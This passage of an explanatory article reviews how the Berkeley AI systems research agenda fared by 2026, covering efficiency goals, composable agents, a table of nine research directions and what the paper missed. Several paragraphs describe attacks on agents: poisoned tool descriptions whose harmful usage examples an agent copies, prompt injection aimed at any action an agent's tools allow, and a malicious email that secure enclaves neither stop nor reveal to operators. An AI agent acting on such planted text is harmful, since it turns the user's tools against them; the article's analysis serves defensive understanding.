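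Their target of a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency in ten years means doubling efficiency every year. They propose to measure it as "intelligence per joule", the useful work a system does for each unit of energy. But intelligence has no agreed unit, and a model that scores 90% on a test isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one that scores 45%. Measuring the energy needed to complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard would be more convincing. Like the Berkeley paper, the roadmap reflects the interests of its authors, many of whom work for chip and AI companies, including Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI.

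### Composable systems

The Berkeley paper criticized AI systems for being monolithic, unlike other software, which developers build from reusable parts. It called for libraries of models and ready-made actions. A car's planner, for example, could select a lane change instead of choosing every movement of the wheel.

Agents now combine models and tools, but mostly through ordinary language. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes descriptions of what each tool does, so developers can connect tools without first agreeing on every detail. Developers can also require a model to answer in a fixed format, but Stoica and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that this mainly controls the form of an answer and does little to check its meaning. They also acknowledged that most breakthroughs still came from a few companies building larger single models.

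Agents are easy to assemble from parts because they can use tools described in text, but this also exposes them to attack. A tool's description can change what an agent does, unlike a programmer's manual, which can't change the program that uses a library. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which the description contains harmful examples of how to use the tool. The agent may copy these examples even if it doesn't obey any instructions in the text.

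### The nine directions in 2026

| Direction | What the paper asked for | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Models that adapt in real time, with simulators that run ahead of events | Coding models that learn from users within hours | Time to test each update, and simulators that follow a changing world |
| Robust decisions | Tracing of data sources and warnings about unfamiliar inputs | Probes, conformal ranges and drift monitors | Reliable warnings about new kinds of change |
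| Explainable decisions | Exact replay, and a way to find which input caused a decision | Repeatable inference, at some cost in speed | Routine replay of an agent's whole task |
| Secure enclaves | Protection for AI programs on other people's machines | Protected GPUs with a small loss of speed | Protection from people who can open the server |
| Adversarial learning | Models that withstand altered inputs and poisoned data | Partial robustness to small image changes, and filters that make jailbreaks harder | A model that resists persistent attackers, and a cheap way to remove bad data |
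| Shared learning | Joint training without leaks, and a reason to take part | Federated learning and differential privacy | Low-cost secure training of large models, and fair incentives |
| Specialised hardware | Gains of orders of magnitude | GPUs and TPUs built for AI | Cheaper movement of data |
| Composable systems | Libraries of reusable models and actions | Agents that connect models and tools through text | Precise specifications for each part |
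| Cloud-edge systems | Work divided between devices and data centres | Designs in which a car or robot falls back on its own computer | Evidence from real connection failures |

Of the research directions, specialised hardware and GPU enclaves came closest to success. Both had clear engineering targets and large companies that could sell the result. Data tracing and exact replay lag behind. They are harder to sell, but that may not be the only reason, because both are also technically difficult.

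### What the Berkeley paper did not foresee

Stoica and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to drive the next generation of AI, with systems that learn by running millions of simulations a second. They did not predict that a single model trained on text would translate, write programs and operate software. Reinforcement learning did become important, but partly as a way to improve such models. One example in the 2024 paper is OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason by working on problems whose answers a program could check.

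They also did not foresee how expensive the leading models would become. In 2017 they wrote that a researcher could test an idea on many GPUs for a few thousand dollars. By 2024, Stoica and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few companies could afford. Outside researchers can still study how to serve, test and attack models, but they depend on those companies for access to the most capable ones.

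The security directions covered prompt injection only in the most general sense. The Berkeley paper warned that attackers could alter a system's inputs to get the decisions they wanted, and gave the example of a stop sign that a car reads as a yield sign. In that example, the attacker can only make the model choose a wrong label from a fixed list, whereas an attacker using prompt injection can aim for any action the agent's tools allow, and may need no technical skill beyond writing a persuasive sentence.

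Enclaves don't protect an agent from a malicious email. They stop other software from interfering with a program, but the email arrives as ordinary input. The enclave would also keep the operator from seeing the attack, and attestation would still succeed because the agent would be running exactly the software its user expected.
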